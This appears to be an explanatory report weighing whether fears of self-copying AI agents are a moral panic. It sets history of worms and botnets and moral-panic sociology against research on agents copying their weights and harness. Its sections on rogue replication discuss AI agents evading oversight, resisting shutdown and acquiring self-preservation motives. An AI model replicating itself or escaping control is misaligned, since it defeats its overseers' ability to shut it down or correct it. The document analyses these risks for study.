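# Fears of self-replicating digital minds: moral panic or proportionate response?

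## What is a self-replicating program, and what do people fear from self-copying AI?

A self-replicating program is software that makes working copies of itself. Programmers first sent such programs across a computer network as experiments in the early 1970s, and hostile ones have been a routine hazard of the internet since the Morris worm of 1988. Some researchers now fear that artificial intelligence (AI) systems could copy themselves from machine to machine until nobody can shut them down. Critics call that fear a moral panic, roughly a surge of public alarm that exceeds the actual threat. Both sides borrow their vocabulary from the older programs.

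### Viruses, worms and botnets

A virus attaches itself to a file or disk and usually spreads only when a person runs or shares that file or disk. *Computer Viruses*, by the American computer scientist Fred Cohen (1987), defines a virus as a program that alters other programs so that each contains a copy of it, possibly a changed one. The entry *virus* in the glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, uses almost the same wording today. Richard Skrenta, a ninth-grader near Pittsburgh, wrote an early example, Elk Cloner, in 1981 as a practical joke. According to the reference article *Computer virus*, it travelled in a game on a floppy disk and displayed a short poem on its fiftieth use.

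A worm is a complete program that spreads over a network from one machine to the next without a carrier, often with no human action. IEEE, the engineers' professional association, uses that independence to distinguish worms from viruses, and notes that a single worm can infect thousands of machines within minutes if conditions favour it. In practice the term is used more loosely, since some worms also infect files.

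A botnet is a group of infected machines that a remote operator controls. The terms "virus" and "worm" instead describe how a program spreads, so an attacker can use a worm to build a botnet. Staniford, Paxson and Weaver (2002) wrote in *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time* that an attacker with vast numbers of captured machines can flood a target with traffic, steal or corrupt sensitive information, and disrupt the network in subtler ways.

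### One worm, step by step

The easiest worm to follow is one whose authors published its workings. Shoch and Hupp (1982), in *The "Worm" Programs*, described a family of worms that they ran at Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center (PARC), where more than 100 networked computers often stood idle at night. Each copy of the worm went through the same cycle:

1. Find a target. The copy started from its own machine's network number and worked upward, sending each address a short query about whether the machine was free.
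2. Get in. When an idle machine returned a positive reply, the copy sent it a request to restart over the network and load a new program.
3. Copy. The idle machine fetched the worm program from the existing copy.
4. Run. The new copy executed some start-up code, for instance to establish which machine it was on.
5. Repeat. The new copy began querying addresses in its turn.

Nobody could restart one of these machines from outside unless its own software accepted the request. A hostile worm follows the same cycle, except that it breaks in. IEEE lists the usual openings as flaws in network services, operating systems and applications, or in the mechanisms that check who a user is. Weaver, Paxson and colleagues, in *A Taxonomy of Computer Worms*, sort worms by how they find targets, what carries them, what sets them running, who might release them, and what payload they bring.

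The payload is whatever the program does once installed, apart from spreading. Cohen separated the two in the code of his sample virus, which has one routine for infecting files, another for deciding when to act, and a third that he left blank for any damage the virus writer might want to do. A payload can also be useful, as in a virus Cohen sketched that asks the user's permission and then compresses programs to save disk space. The PARC worms also carried benign payloads, including a cartoon of the day and an alarm clock that telephoned people.

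A program can do harm just by spreading, even if it carries no payload. Shoch and Hupp left a small test worm running one night and returned to find that dozens of machines had crashed. When they restarted one, the worm took it over and it crashed again. They suspected that one copy had become corrupted on its way between machines, so that every computer it reached failed on start-up. Some of the affected computers were behind locked doors. As a precaution, Shoch and Hupp had built in a special stop message, which someone writing a hostile worm would have no reason to include. When they sent it across the network, every copy halted, leaving 100 crashed machines around the building.

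### The idea before the outbreaks

In the 1940s, the mathematician John von Neumann worked out how a machine could build a copy of itself without needing an endless series of blueprints inside blueprints. As *Self-Replicating Language Models* (Hintze, 2026) summarises his answer, the machine uses a single description twice. It first follows the description as instructions for building the offspring, then copies the description into the offspring without interpreting it.

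In 1971, Bob Thomas of the research firm Bolt Beranek and Newman wrote Creeper, a program that moved between computers on the Arpanet, the internet's forerunner, without copying itself. A later version by Ray Tomlinson sometimes copied itself. A companion program, Reaper, moved through the network to find copies of Creeper and log them out.

Novelists imagined self-replicating programs more capable than those engineers could build. In John Brunner's *The Shockwave Rider* (1975), nobody can kill a "tapeworm" program while the network it lives in exists. Shoch and Hupp took the name "worm" from Brunner and opened their paper with a passage from the novel, commenting that such a program was well beyond current capabilities. In Thomas Ryan's *The Adolescence of P-1* (1977), an artificial intelligence takes over computers in order to survive, which is close to what people fear today. Scientific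 American credits the two novels with helping to promote the idea of a replicating program. Fiction had therefore described unkillable software more than a decade before the Morris worm. That is some reason to ask whether the present alarm comes from fiction or from evidence, though an old fear can still be correct.

Cohen's work in the 1980s made computer viruses a research subject. In November 1983 he wrote an experimental one in eight hours. His colleague Len Adleman came up with the name "virus", although such programs, including Elk Cloner, already existed. In five trials on a shared university computer, the virus gave Cohen full control in under an hour each time, and once in under five minutes. The administrators then banned further security experiments, which Cohen attributed to fear.

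Cohen also proved that no program can identify every virus. Suppose a perfect detector existed. Someone could write a program that runs the detector on itself and infects other files only if the detector labels it clean. The detector would be wrong either way, because the program spreads if labeled clean and infects nothing if labeled a virus. The proof rules out only a perfect detector. In the same paper, Cohen noted that for any particular virus, some detector can catch it, although some virus can also evade any given detector. He was less cautious about the consequences. He thought a virus with a delayed trigger, spreading through the world's computers, would likely stop most computer use for a significant period, so forecasts of general collapse date from about the time the word "virus" was first applied to programs.

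### What an AI system would have to copy

A language model, the kind of AI behind today's chatbots, takes in text and produces text. It cannot reproduce on its own. Hintze points out that a model cannot normally read its own weights, the file of learned numbers that a computer needs to run it. But an AI agent, which is a language model connected to tools, can act on computers over many steps. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes a loop in which the model plans how to make progress, acts through its tools, observes the outcome, and starts again. Software called the harness turns the model's text into actions and feeds the results back to the model. If the tools include access to the disk that holds the weights, the agent can copy them exactly and with little effort, like any other file.

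According to *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), an AI agent that replicates must transfer its weights, its harness, and its prompt, the written instructions that give it its task. The destination must also be able to run the copy, which for a capable model requires specialised processors with a great deal of memory. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) defines replication as creating a complete, functional replica on other machines without human supervision. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025) also requires a precise copy with the same functions as the original. The stricter definition seems right for the fear at issue, because an agent that installs some other model on a second machine has shown most of the skill needed to replicate but has not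 copied itself.

Large AI models are far bigger than older self-replicating programs. Some of Cohen's viruses took up less than 100 bytes. The largest set of weights that Air and colleagues used took up about 119 gigabytes, more than a billion times as much, and needed two data-centre processors that rent for $5 to $8 an hour. Hintze concludes that the covert spread of a current large model would be easy to detect, but adds that better hardware and algorithms may change this.

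### Why planning matters and consciousness does not

In this report, "digital mind" means an AI system that pursues goals by planning and adapting, and the term implies nothing about whether the system has experiences. Its ability to plan would make it a different threat from an ordinary worm. An ordinary worm can break in only by the methods its author gave it, so a machine without the flaws those methods exploit is safe from it. An AI agent can examine an unfamiliar machine, look for a weakness, and try something else if the first attempt fails. Air and colleagues expect AI to lead to worms that discover new vulnerabilities and stay on machines despite defenders' attempts to remove them.

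None of this requires the system to feel anything. When Reid and colleagues write that an agent "plans", they mean that it produces outputs people would associate with planning if a human produced them. In Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, Antoine Casanova-Mazet, a business-school head of innovation who has built AI systems, called one such system "a worm with a planner attached, not consciousness scaling". A hospital locked out of its records is in the same trouble whether or not the system has experiences.

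"Adapting" can also mean evolving, as living things do over generations through inherited variation and selection. Hintze observes that exact copies of a weight file don't vary, so a population that spreads by plain file copying does not evolve. The adaptation that matters for the near-term threat happens within a single run, as an agent tries things and observes the results.

### Three claims inside one fear

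Researchers call the feared outcome rogue replication: an AI system copies itself and obtains computing power without permission, outside anyone's control. Air and colleagues trace this threat model to METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, which set it out in 2024. The phrase packs together three claims that can be true or false separately:

- People will release worms driven by AI.
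- AI systems will copy themselves without anyone asking them to.
- Nobody could remove such copies, and they would do catastrophic harm.

Governments at the 2024 AI Seoul Summit worried about a "capability or propensity" to evade oversight, including by autonomous replication. Capability here means what a system can do when instructed, and propensity means what it tends to do unasked. Proposed limits on AI differ along similar lines, and *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* quotes both kinds. The computer scientist Stuart Russell wants no attempts at self-replication, which is a rule about behaviour. Yoshua Bengio and co-signatories make the much more demanding proposal that no system should be *able* to copy itself without explicit human approval and assistance.

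An AI-driven worm needs only the capability to spread, because a person supplies the intention. The threat also depends on whether criminals or states want such a tool, and whether it serves them better than the cheaper ones they already have. Jeff Watkins, an AI officer at a consultancy, told Live Science that the realistic near-term worry is attackers using agents to speed up familiar break-ins, which need not involve self-copying.

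To copy itself unasked, a model needs the propensity as well as the ability. Telling a model to replicate provides no evidence of that propensity, however well the model does. The relevant evidence comes from observing agents that have been given some other task. Air and colleagues repeat the theoretical argument that training for long tasks may favour self-preservation, because an agent does better at such tasks if it stays running and controls more resources. They also accept that current systems may not yet have any lasting motivation to replicate.

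The fear of self-copying AI goes beyond cybersecurity because of the claim that its spread could be permanent and catastrophic. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) argues that reliable replication could mean permanent loss of human control, since switching off a server does nothing about the copies elsewhere. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) holds that if one powerful system gets loose "there may be no wrestling back control". Air and colleagues write, more cautiously, of "no single off switch", which is true of nearly every hostile worm ever released and does not mean that removal is impossible. Persistence and catastrophe also need not occur together, because a program could linger for years while doing very little, or do great damage in a day and be gone. Assessing these claims requires evidence about how defenders clean up infections, how many machines could host a copy, and what a copy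 could do from there. It does not require any sign of a machine's own ambition, since in the scenario of *Superintelligence Strategy* one person starts the process by releasing a capable agent without safeguards.

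## What makes a public fear a moral panic?

"Moral panic" began as a sociological term with a narrower meaning than it usually has in arguments about technology. Stanley Cohen developed it in *Folk Devils and Moral Panics* (1972), a study of how Britain reacted to fights at the seaside. Journalists and politicians then took it up. *Conceptualizing Moral Panic through a Moral Economy of Harm* (Hier, 2002) cites a press database that listed 11 variations on its use in British national newspapers in 1989 and 89 by 1993. In this looser use, it often means little more than "calm down". *On the concept of moral panic* (Garland, 2008) describes the charge of moral panic as a familiar move in any public conversation about risk. Anyone who uses the term seriously has to show that the alarm exceeded the threat and that people directed it at a culprit.

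### The mods and rockers

Mods and rockers were rival British youth subcultures whose members fought at Clacton and other resorts in 1964. Cohen thought the fights differed little from the brawls young people had been having since the 1950s. What interested him was the reaction, which he suspected was typical of many others. Critcher (2008), in *Moral Panic Analysis*, divides Cohen's description into six steps:

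1. A group, event or condition comes to look like a threat to society's values and interests.
2. The mass media present it as a stereotype.
3. Editors, bishops and politicians take a moral stand against it.
4. Recognised experts offer diagnoses and remedies.
5. The authorities find new ways of coping or, more often, fall back on old ones.
6. The problem disappears, sinks from view, or gets worse and becomes more visible.

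Cohen did not think the sequence inevitable, and it can break off at any point.

Cohen gave the press the largest role in the panic over mods and rockers. Newspapers exaggerated what had happened, predicted dire consequences if nobody acted, and made the words "mod" and "rocker" into symbols of menace. He saw no conspiracy in this, because reporters normally look for disruption. Campaigners, whom he called moral entrepreneurs, pressed for someone to stamp the behaviour out. Police, courts and politicians began to see signs of it everywhere and turned a local worry into a national one. The Open University stresses that these groups worked closely together, with the press giving judges, police chiefs and politicians a platform to issue warnings and demand strong action. When Cohen interviewed members of the public, he found that they could accept the basic media images and still be sceptical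 of them.

The reaction also produced evidence that seemed to justify it. Cavanagh (2007), in *Taxonomies of anxiety*, recounts that after Clacton the police made more arrests and the courts convicted more people. The sociologist Jock Young had described the same loop in the policing of marijuana smokers, where indignation puts pressure on the police, who look harder and make more arrests, and the new figures cause further alarm. The count of incidents can therefore rise simply because more people are looking for them.

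Parliament strengthened a drugs law that was already in progress and introduced another on criminal damage in direct response to the fights. Cohen thought these measures were as much ritual as remedy. He thought the mods and rockers had become "folk devils", at whom adults could direct a wider unease about the newly affluent society of the 1960s. The role of this wider unease is harder to test. Garland reports the criminologist Paul Rock's complaint that much writing on moral panics never shows that such unease existed, let alone that it caused the outcry.

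### Five criteria, and how to spot excess

Two sociologists turned Cohen's story into a checklist. Goode and Ben-Yehuda (2009), in *Moral Panics*, a book whose first edition appeared in 1994, look for five features:

- Concern: people worry more than before about a group's behaviour and its consequences, as polls, press coverage and lobbying show.
- Hostility: they treat the group as an enemy of respectable society.
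- Consensus: a sizeable part of society, though not necessarily all of it, agrees that the threat is serious and that the group is to blame.
- Disproportionality: the concern exceeds what the objective harm would justify.
- Volatility: the alarm flares up and soon subsides, though it may return.

Most of this list also describes a sensible reaction to a serious wrong. When a menace is real, people ought to be concerned about it, feel hostile to those responsible, and broadly agree about it. Alarm over a brief danger will naturally be brief. Goode and Ben-Yehuda accept that the concept of moral panic rests on disproportionality.

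Hostility separates a moral panic from other kinds of excessive fear. Goode (2008), in *Moral Panics and Disproportionality*, finds it difficult to imagine a moral panic without a folk devil, a person or group blamed for the threat. But people can blame the wrong group for a real danger. AIDS is among the subjects that researchers have most often studied as a moral panic. Much of the early hostility to gay men was unjustified, but the disease went on to kill tens of millions of people.

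Goode and Ben-Yehuda judge whether a fear is excessive by looking first for exaggerated or invented figures. In the United States, campaigners galvanised by the 1981 murder of a Florida boy, Adam Walsh, claimed that 1.5 million children went missing every year. Congress passed two laws before journalists began to dispute the numbers in 1985. Sometimes the threat does not exist, as with the satanic cults that supposedly tortured children in day-care centres. Another sign is that people neglect equal or greater harms. In an example Goode and Ben-Yehuda borrow from the sociologist Barry Glassner, American pundits called "road rage" a plague when it killed a couple of dozen motorists a year and crashes involving alcohol killed around 16,000 people.

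Goode's later article adds more signs of a moral panic. Atrocity stories circulate and turn out to be false. Commentators present the rarest and worst outcome as typical, and nobody checks whether it is. Politicians propose to suspend ordinary constitutional protections, activists attach their own causes to the scare, and people use words such as "plague", "epidemic" and "contagious". His example is LSD. In 1966 a New Jersey official in charge of studying narcotics called it a greater danger than the Vietnam War. The following year the journal *Science* published a report that LSD damaged chromosomes, and the news spread across the country. A detailed refutation in 1971 got far less attention.

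Heated vocabulary is weak evidence of a moral panic, especially when the subject is computers, since "epidemic" is an ordinary technical description of a spreading worm. A false atrocity story is much better evidence, because anyone can check it against the facts, whatever they think of the person telling it.

Goode and Ben-Yehuda also compare three explanations of where panics start. On the grassroots account, they grow out of anxieties many ordinary people already have. On the elite-engineered account, a powerful group knowingly whips up an exaggerated fear to distract attention from problems it cannot or will not solve. On the interest-group account, panics start in the middle ranks of society, with groups such as professional bodies and campaigning organisations. Goode and Ben-Yehuda think elites play only a marginal part, and that the most effective panics combine popular feeling with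 middle-class agitation. *Policing the Crisis* (1978), by the cultural theorist Stuart Hall and colleagues, gave the authorities a much larger role in the British alarm over "mugging" in 1972–73. Newspapers took their picture of the crime from police and judges, then presented their own reaction as public opinion, which the authorities could then cite. None of these origins shows that a fear is mistaken, because a campaigner with something to gain from an alarm may still be right.

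### Can anyone measure disproportion?

The mugging study provoked the most important objection to the whole approach. In *Mugging as a Moral Panic*, Waddington (1995, first published in 1986) accused Hall's team of misreading the crime statistics by confusing rates of change with increments of change. If robberies rise from 100 to 200 one year and to 320 the next, the percentage increase falls from 100 to 60, but the number of added robberies grows from 100 to 120. Waddington concluded that the figures supported the opposite of what Hall's team had claimed. He also argued that without an agreed measure of proportion, nobody can tell a moral panic from a sober appraisal of a real problem. In 2002, the sociologists Cornwell and Linders went further and called the concept virtually useless.

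Goode replies that such critics contradict themselves by saying that nobody can weigh concern against harm, then calling the public's reaction to LSD reasonable, which requires that weighing. This seems a fair criticism of Cornwell and Linders, but it doesn't supply the measure that Waddington asked for. Goode's own measure is a comparison with alcohol, which also causes delusions and reckless behaviour and damages unborn children, yet aroused no comparable outrage in the 1960s. The comparison shows that Americans held the two drugs to different standards, but by itself it can't show whether they feared LSD too much or alcohol too little. Judging that requires knowing what proportion of users came to harm, which Goode faults reporters of the time for not asking.

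Garland takes a middle position that I find hard to improve on, so it deserves stating in full.

Researchers can measure conduct, damage and even the size of a risk well enough to detect exaggeration, but they have no comparable measure for judging other people's moral reactions. Two people can agree on the number of robberies, for example, and still disagree about how much outrage a robbery deserves.

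Concern is also hard to measure. Hier relays a criticism by the sociologist Sheldon Ungar, who noticed that researchers often use press coverage or new laws to stand in for public feeling. Journalists and legislators are several steps removed from the public. Frightening headlines show that editors were worried, or that they expected readers to be, but polls may give a different result.

Cohen insisted in the 2002 edition of his book that the term "moral panic" implies only exaggeration and overreaction, not that the problem is imaginary, as critics had taken it to mean. The fights at Clacton, for example, did happen. Goode and Ben-Yehuda likewise accept that methamphetamine is a harmful drug while doubting newspaper stories of "instant addiction". One genuine incident therefore does not refute a charge of moral panic, and a danger may be more than negligible even if a headline exaggerates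 it.

### Fear of new technology

In 2001 Ungar argued that the concept of moral panic fits technological and environmental risks badly. In a classic moral panic, powerful people blame a weak group and propose a remedy. With nuclear power, by contrast, much of the pressure came from the public, who turned against the officials and companies in charge. Blame passed from one institution to another, in what Ungar called "roulette dynamics", while experts contradicted each other and no remedy was final.

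According to Critcher's summary, Hier replied in 2003 that the two kinds of alarm are more alike than Ungar supposed, and that a society preoccupied with risk will probably have more moral panics. Cavanagh tested Ungar's scheme on British fears about the internet between 1995 and 2000. She found an obvious folk devil, the paedophile in the chatroom, but newspapers also blamed internet providers and governments. Journalists raised the alarm, police and ministers took it over, and grassroots pressure groups joined in later. Her case shows that one scare can follow both patterns, but it is weaker evidence about fears of nuclear power, which have no equally obvious villain.

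Other writers treat fears of technology as a separate category. Adam Thierer, an American policy analyst, popularised the word "technopanic" in *Technopanics, Threat Inflation, and the Danger of an Information Technology Precautionary Principle* (2013). He used it for an intense public, political and academic reaction to a new medium or technology, especially one that young people use. He attributed these reactions to nostalgia, generational differences, the market for bad news, and interest groups that profit from alarm, and he cited talk of a "cyber Pearl Harbor" as an example of threat inflation. He feared that legislators would pre-emptively restrict useful technologies to which people could have adapted.

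The psychologist Amy Orben asked why such alarms keep returning in *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* (2020). In 1941 an American paediatrician reported that more than half of the children she had studied were severely addicted to crime dramas on radio and film, which closely resembles later worries about screens. In the cycle Orben describes, people become anxious about a new technology, and politicians take up the worry but leave scientists to find the answers. The scientists start almost from scratch, with little theory carried over from the previous technology. Before they reach firm conclusions, another technology arrives and the process begins again.

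American horror comics fit her description well. The psychiatrist Fredric Wertham, who worked with young offenders, argued from 1948 that comics caused delinquency, and gave examples of boys who had read them and turned to crime. Goode and Ben-Yehuda report that by 1952 Americans were buying between 80 and 100 million comic books a week. At that scale, many boys who never broke the law must have read them too, so Wertham's examples proved very little.

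Past technological fears that proved wrong are weaker evidence against a new one than they seem, because people who collect panics tend to leave out the warnings that came true. Garland notes that analysts seldom call a fear a moral panic when they share the moral concern behind it. He also describes how Philip Jenkins, after a decade of debunking exaggerated menaces, set out to show that child pornography on the internet was another, but concluded that it was a real problem the public had neglected. Most of the cases that Thierer and Orben discuss also concern what a medium does to its users, especially children, so they are a poorer guide to technologies that can do physical or financial damage directly.

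### Harm that has not happened yet

Ungar's hardest point to answer, as Cavanagh presents it, is that a risk always lies in the future, so there are no facts that could show it is exaggerated. If Ungar is right, it makes no sense to call fear of a danger a moral panic before the danger has caused harm.

Past harm works reasonably well for judging whether fear of street robbery or drunk driving is proportionate, but it fails for anything new. A cracked dam drowns nobody until it bursts, so judged by past harm, every warning before then is an overreaction.

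The usual alternative is to calculate expected harm by multiplying the size of each possible harm by its probability and adding the results. Suppose an engineer thinks that each year a dam has a 1% chance of bursting and doing $10 billion of damage, and a 10% chance of a leak costing $50 million. The expected harm is $100 million plus $5 million, or $105 million a year. Spending $20 million a year to remove most of that risk would be a bargain, even though in most years nothing would have happened without it.

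Now suppose a second engineer puts the chance of a burst at 1 in 10,000. Her total is $6 million a year, and the same spending looks wasteful. The two engineers agree about what a flood would do and disagree only about the probability of a burst, which experience will be slow to settle. The chance of ten years without a burst is 90% on the first engineer's estimate and 99.9% on the second's, so a decade without one would be only weak evidence for the lower estimate.

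Judging a response by its outcome can also mislead, because whether it was excessive depends on what people had good reason to believe beforehand. Goode and Ben-Yehuda list the American swine flu campaign of 1976 and the "Y2K" computer-date problem among fears that came to little. Officials vaccinated a quarter of the population before abandoning the flu programme, and Y2K caused only minor, scattered failures. But programmers had spent years repairing the faulty code, and successful repairs would have prevented serious failures.

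Anyone can make a fear look proportionate to its expected harm by attaching a tiny, invented probability to an enormous loss. The remedy is to break the feared event into steps and look for evidence about each. If a disaster needs three things to go wrong, and each has a 10% chance once the previous one has happened, the chance of the whole sequence is 1 in 1,000. Someone who calls that disaster likely is already exaggerating. Ungar therefore goes too far, because people can check a forecast against current evidence before they know the outcome.

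### Four tests

Four tests follow from these arguments, and all of them work on a danger that has not yet materialised:

1. Accuracy of claims. Are the figures and the accounts of particular incidents true? The claim about 1.5 million missing children came to grief here.
2. Comparison with other harms. Do people worry to a similar degree about dangers of similar size? For a new danger the comparison has to use expected harm, with the probabilities stated openly, because a comparison of past damage will always favour complacency.
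3. Fit of the response to the threat. Would the proposed measures reduce the harm, and at a reasonable cost? A cheap precaution can be proportionate to an unlikely disaster when a sweeping ban would not be. A law passed mainly as a ritual fails even if the problem is serious.
4. Whether concern follows evidence. Does alarm grow when new findings support it and shrink when they don't? The LSD scare failed, because the refutation of the chromosome study made so little difference.

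The fourth test also applies to people who dismiss an alarm. Jenkins passed it when he dropped his thesis after looking at the material. A sceptic whose confidence stays the same whatever investigators find has also stopped responding to evidence.

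## What harm did the worst worms and botnets do?

The first two tests depend on knowing what self-replicating programs have done so far. Five outbreaks dominate that record: the Morris worm of 1988, ILOVEYOU in 2000, Mirai in 2016, and WannaCry and NotPetya, which struck within seven weeks of each other in 2017. These are extreme cases, and most self-replicating programs have done far less harm. Brock (2000) told a US Senate subcommittee in his testimony, *Critical Infrastructure Protection*, that antivirus companies were finding 20 to 30 new viruses every day. Officials at the FBI's warning centre considered most viruses relatively harmless or stoppable with existing antivirus software.

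### The Morris worm (1988)

Robert Tappan Morris, a first-year graduate student at Cornell, released his worm on the evening of 2 November 1988. *Virus Highlights Need for Improved Internet Management* (1989), a report by GAO, the US Congress's auditors, describes four ways the worm got into other machines. Sendmail, a program for delivering email, had a debugging feature that let a remote user send over a program. The worm also exploited a flaw in Fingerd, a utility for looking up a user's name or telephone extension. It guessed passwords too, and from an infected machine it could enter others on the local network that trusted that machine. The first reports came in at 9 p.m. Eastern time, and by early morning the worm had infected thousands of computers.

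Nobody knows exactly how many thousands of computers the Morris worm infected. The usual figure is 6,000, about a tenth of the 60,000 or so computers then on the internet. GAO traced that figure to press accounts, which reportedly took an estimate that the worm had infected 10% of the machines at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and applied it to the whole internet. But the worm ran on only two families of computer, and other sites had different proportions of vulnerable machines. A Harvard researcher who questioned users over the internet put the total between 1,000 and 3,000.

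A mistake in how the worm copied itself slowed infected machines to a crawl, as the federal appeals court explained when it later heard Morris's case. Before installing itself, the worm checked whether the machine already had a copy. Morris feared that administrators would protect their machines by programming them to report a copy falsely, so he made the worm install itself anyway every seventh time a machine reported one. He badly underestimated how often the worm would check the same machine. A machine that reported a copy 70 times would end up with ten extra copies, all competing for its processor and looking for more machines to infect.

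The worm mostly hurt researchers and the staff who ran their computers. It reached most of the major American research centres, and many sites disconnected from the internet. It destroyed no files and did not affect classified or operational military systems. The Harvard researcher estimated the cost at between $100,000 and $10 million. The low end looks too low, since NASA's Ames Research Center and the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory alone put their losses at $72,500 and $100,000, mainly in staff time. Experts told GAO that with a few changes the worm could have erased files, or gone unnoticed for weeks while it altered them.

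Programmers at the University of California, Berkeley, had posted fixes for both software flaws by late the next night, and by Friday evening, two days after the release, most sites were clean. Some still had not reconnected to the internet almost a month later. According to the appeals court, Morris and a friend at Harvard sent an anonymous message explaining how to kill the worm, but the network was so clogged that it arrived too late. In 1990 a jury convicted him under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, a law that GAO had said the year before had not been tried against such programs. The judge sentenced him to three years' probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050.

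The outbreak also led to the first computer emergency response team. Users who spotted the worm did not know whom to tell, and researchers at the Los Alamos laboratory received conflicting advice about which repair to install. Within about two weeks DARPA, the Pentagon agency that created the internet's forerunner, founded the Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT) at Carnegie Mellon University. CERT began with a core of five people and more than 100 specialists on call, and it could recommend measures but not order them.

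### ILOVEYOU (2000)

ILOVEYOU arrived as an email, usually from someone the recipient knew, with an attachment called LOVE-LETTER-FOR-YOU. Anyone who deleted the email was safe. If the recipient opened the attachment on a Windows computer, the program tried to send itself to everyone in the address books of Outlook, Microsoft's email software. It also replaced picture, video and music files with copies of itself and tried to install a program that stole passwords. Brock classed it as both a virus and a worm. Melissa, a similar program from the year before, mailed itself to only the first 50 addresses and came out at a weekend, whereas ILOVEYOU surfaced in Asia on Thursday, 4 May 2000, and spread west as offices opened.

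By 6 p.m. US Eastern time that day, CERT had received more than 400 reports involving over 420,000 computers. The BBC's *Love Bug's creator tracked down to repair shop in Manila* gives a much larger figure, 45 million machines within a day, but qualifies it with "reportedly" and cites no source. CERT heard only from organisations that chose to contact it, so the true total could be far above 420,000, but that doesn't justify accepting a figure a hundred times as large.

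Email was the main thing that stopped working. The British Parliament closed its email network for several hours, and companies including Ford and AT&T had to take networks offline. Brock's team contacted 20 US federal agencies and found that 13 had widespread infections, while most of the others had escaped because they used different email software. The Department of Health and Human Services received about 3 million infected messages, and parts of it had disrupted email for up to six days. At NASA the program damaged at least 1,000 files, some beyond recovery. Many agencies tried to block every message that mentioned ILOVEYOU, and some also blocked warnings about the program as a result.

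Most victims lost time, and some lost files. Brock mentioned no injuries, and key government services kept running. A health official told Brock's team that a disease outbreak during the loss of email would have put the nation's health at risk, but none occurred. Early estimates of the worldwide damage ran from $100 million to more than $10 billion. Brock told the senators that GAO had no basis for commenting on the total, because lost productivity is hard to measure and companies rarely disclose their losses from attacks.

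The outbreak faded as antivirus companies released updates and administrators cleaned their machines. The Department of Agriculture had to wait until after 1 p.m. for its update, partly because the supplier's other customers around the world wanted it too. At least 14 versions of the program appeared, some with subject lines such as "Joke" or "Mother's Day" that got past filters set for the original. Investigators traced the program to a flat in Manila and a computer science student, Onel de Guzman. He never faced trial because the Philippines had no law against hacking, and he admitted writing the program only two decades later.

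### Mirai (2016)

Mirai spread among security cameras, video recorders and home routers. An infected device contacted random internet addresses until another device answered, then tried to log in with ten username and password pairs from a list of 62. Many of these were factory settings that owners had never changed. If a pair worked, the infected device reported the login to a server, and a separate program logged in and installed Mirai. The newly infected device then searched for others while it waited for commands from the botnet's operator.

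*Understanding the Mirai Botnet*, by Antonakakis, April and colleagues, measures Mirai's size more reliably than anyone has measured the other four outbreaks. The team monitored 4.7 million internet addresses for probes with a technical quirk peculiar to Mirai. Mirai infected 11,000 devices in its first ten minutes on 1 August 2016 and nearly 65,000 in 20 hours. The number settled between 200,000 and 300,000 in September, then peaked at 600,000 in late November. Home devices often change address, so counting addresses can greatly overstate the number of infected devices. Over seven months, Mirai probes came from 55.4 million addresses, more than 90 times the peak number of devices.

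The infected cameras and routers mostly kept working, and the harm was to the targets that the botnet's operators told them to flood with traffic. In September 2016 the operators attacked the website of Brian Krebs, an American journalist who writes about cybercrime, with 623 gigabits of traffic per second. Bursztein's *Inside the infamous Mirai IoT Botnet* recounts that Akamai, the company protecting the site, withdrew its help. The next month the operators flooded Dyn, whose servers translate the names of websites into the numerical addresses that computers use. Many people could not reach Amazon, Netflix, PayPal, Reddit or Twitter, although those companies' own machines were working.

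In late November a faulty version of Mirai tried to take over routers belonging to customers of Deutsche Telekom, a German internet provider, and knocked 900,000 of them offline. The whole botnet had fewer devices than that at its peak, so many of those routers can never have joined it.

Antonakakis and colleagues recorded 15,194 attacks on 5,046 targets. These included game servers, a Russian cooking blog, an Italian politician's website and two sites run by Chinese dissidents. Lonestar Cell, a telephone company in Liberia, suffered 616 attacks, more than any other target. Some press reports said these attacks took down the whole country's internet, but other observers disputed this. The known harm in all these cases was lost service and lost business. Lost service can also silence somebody, as it did Krebs until another company agreed to protect him.

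By the end of February 2017, Mirai had shrunk to about 100,000 devices. Deutsche Telekom had repaired its routers soon after the attack, and other providers seem to have acted too, since infected devices on Telefónica Colombia's network fell by 98.5%. Restarting a device also cleared the infection, but the device could be infected again. The code outlasted the original botnet because its author had published it on a hacking forum the previous September. Rival groups soon ran their own versions and attacked each other's control servers. Paras Jha, a student at Rutgers University, and two other men pleaded guilty in a US federal court to charges including their part in Mirai. Daniel Kaye, the British hacker behind the version that hit Deutsche Telekom, received a suspended prison sentence in Germany.

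### WannaCry (2017)

WannaCry combined a worm with ransomware, software that encrypts a victim's files so that attackers can demand payment to unlock them. It entered computers through a flaw in Windows file sharing, using EternalBlue, a tool that the US National Security Agency had developed and a hacking group had leaked in April 2017. Microsoft had released a fix in March, but many organisations had not installed it. On 12 May the worm hit more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries. The fullest official account of its effects on patients is *Investigation* (2017), a report on the National Health Service (NHS) in England by the National Audit Office, Britain's public spending auditor.

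The worm locked staff out of devices at 34 of England's 236 NHS trusts, which run hospitals and other services, and at 595 general practices. Another 46 trusts, more than the worm locked out, reported disruption but did not count themselves as infected. Some of these had shut down their own email and other systems as a precaution because central advice came too late, and others shared data or systems with an infected trust.

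Doctors and nurses could not open patients' records or send test results, and some used pen and paper instead. The worm infected 1,220 pieces of diagnostic equipment, about 1% of the NHS total, and trusts disconnected others to protect them. Five hospitals had to divert emergency ambulances, and two were still diverting patients four days later. NHS England identified 6,912 cancelled appointments. It estimated a total of about 19,494, based on the normal ratio of follow-up to first appointments and excluding cancelled visits to general practitioners. At least 139 patients with possible cancer had an urgent referral cancelled.

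No NHS organisation reported harm to a patient, but this is limited evidence because the National Audit Office relied on trusts to report any harm through their usual channels. In a 2019 study in *npj Digital Medicine*, Ghafur and colleagues found that infected hospitals had about 6% fewer admissions a day than normal, with planned admissions down 9% and emergency admissions down 4%. Total activity across all English trusts did not change significantly, and the researchers found no difference in deaths. But deaths over so short a period are a crude measure of harm, and would not include someone whose cancer became untreatable because of a delayed diagnosis.

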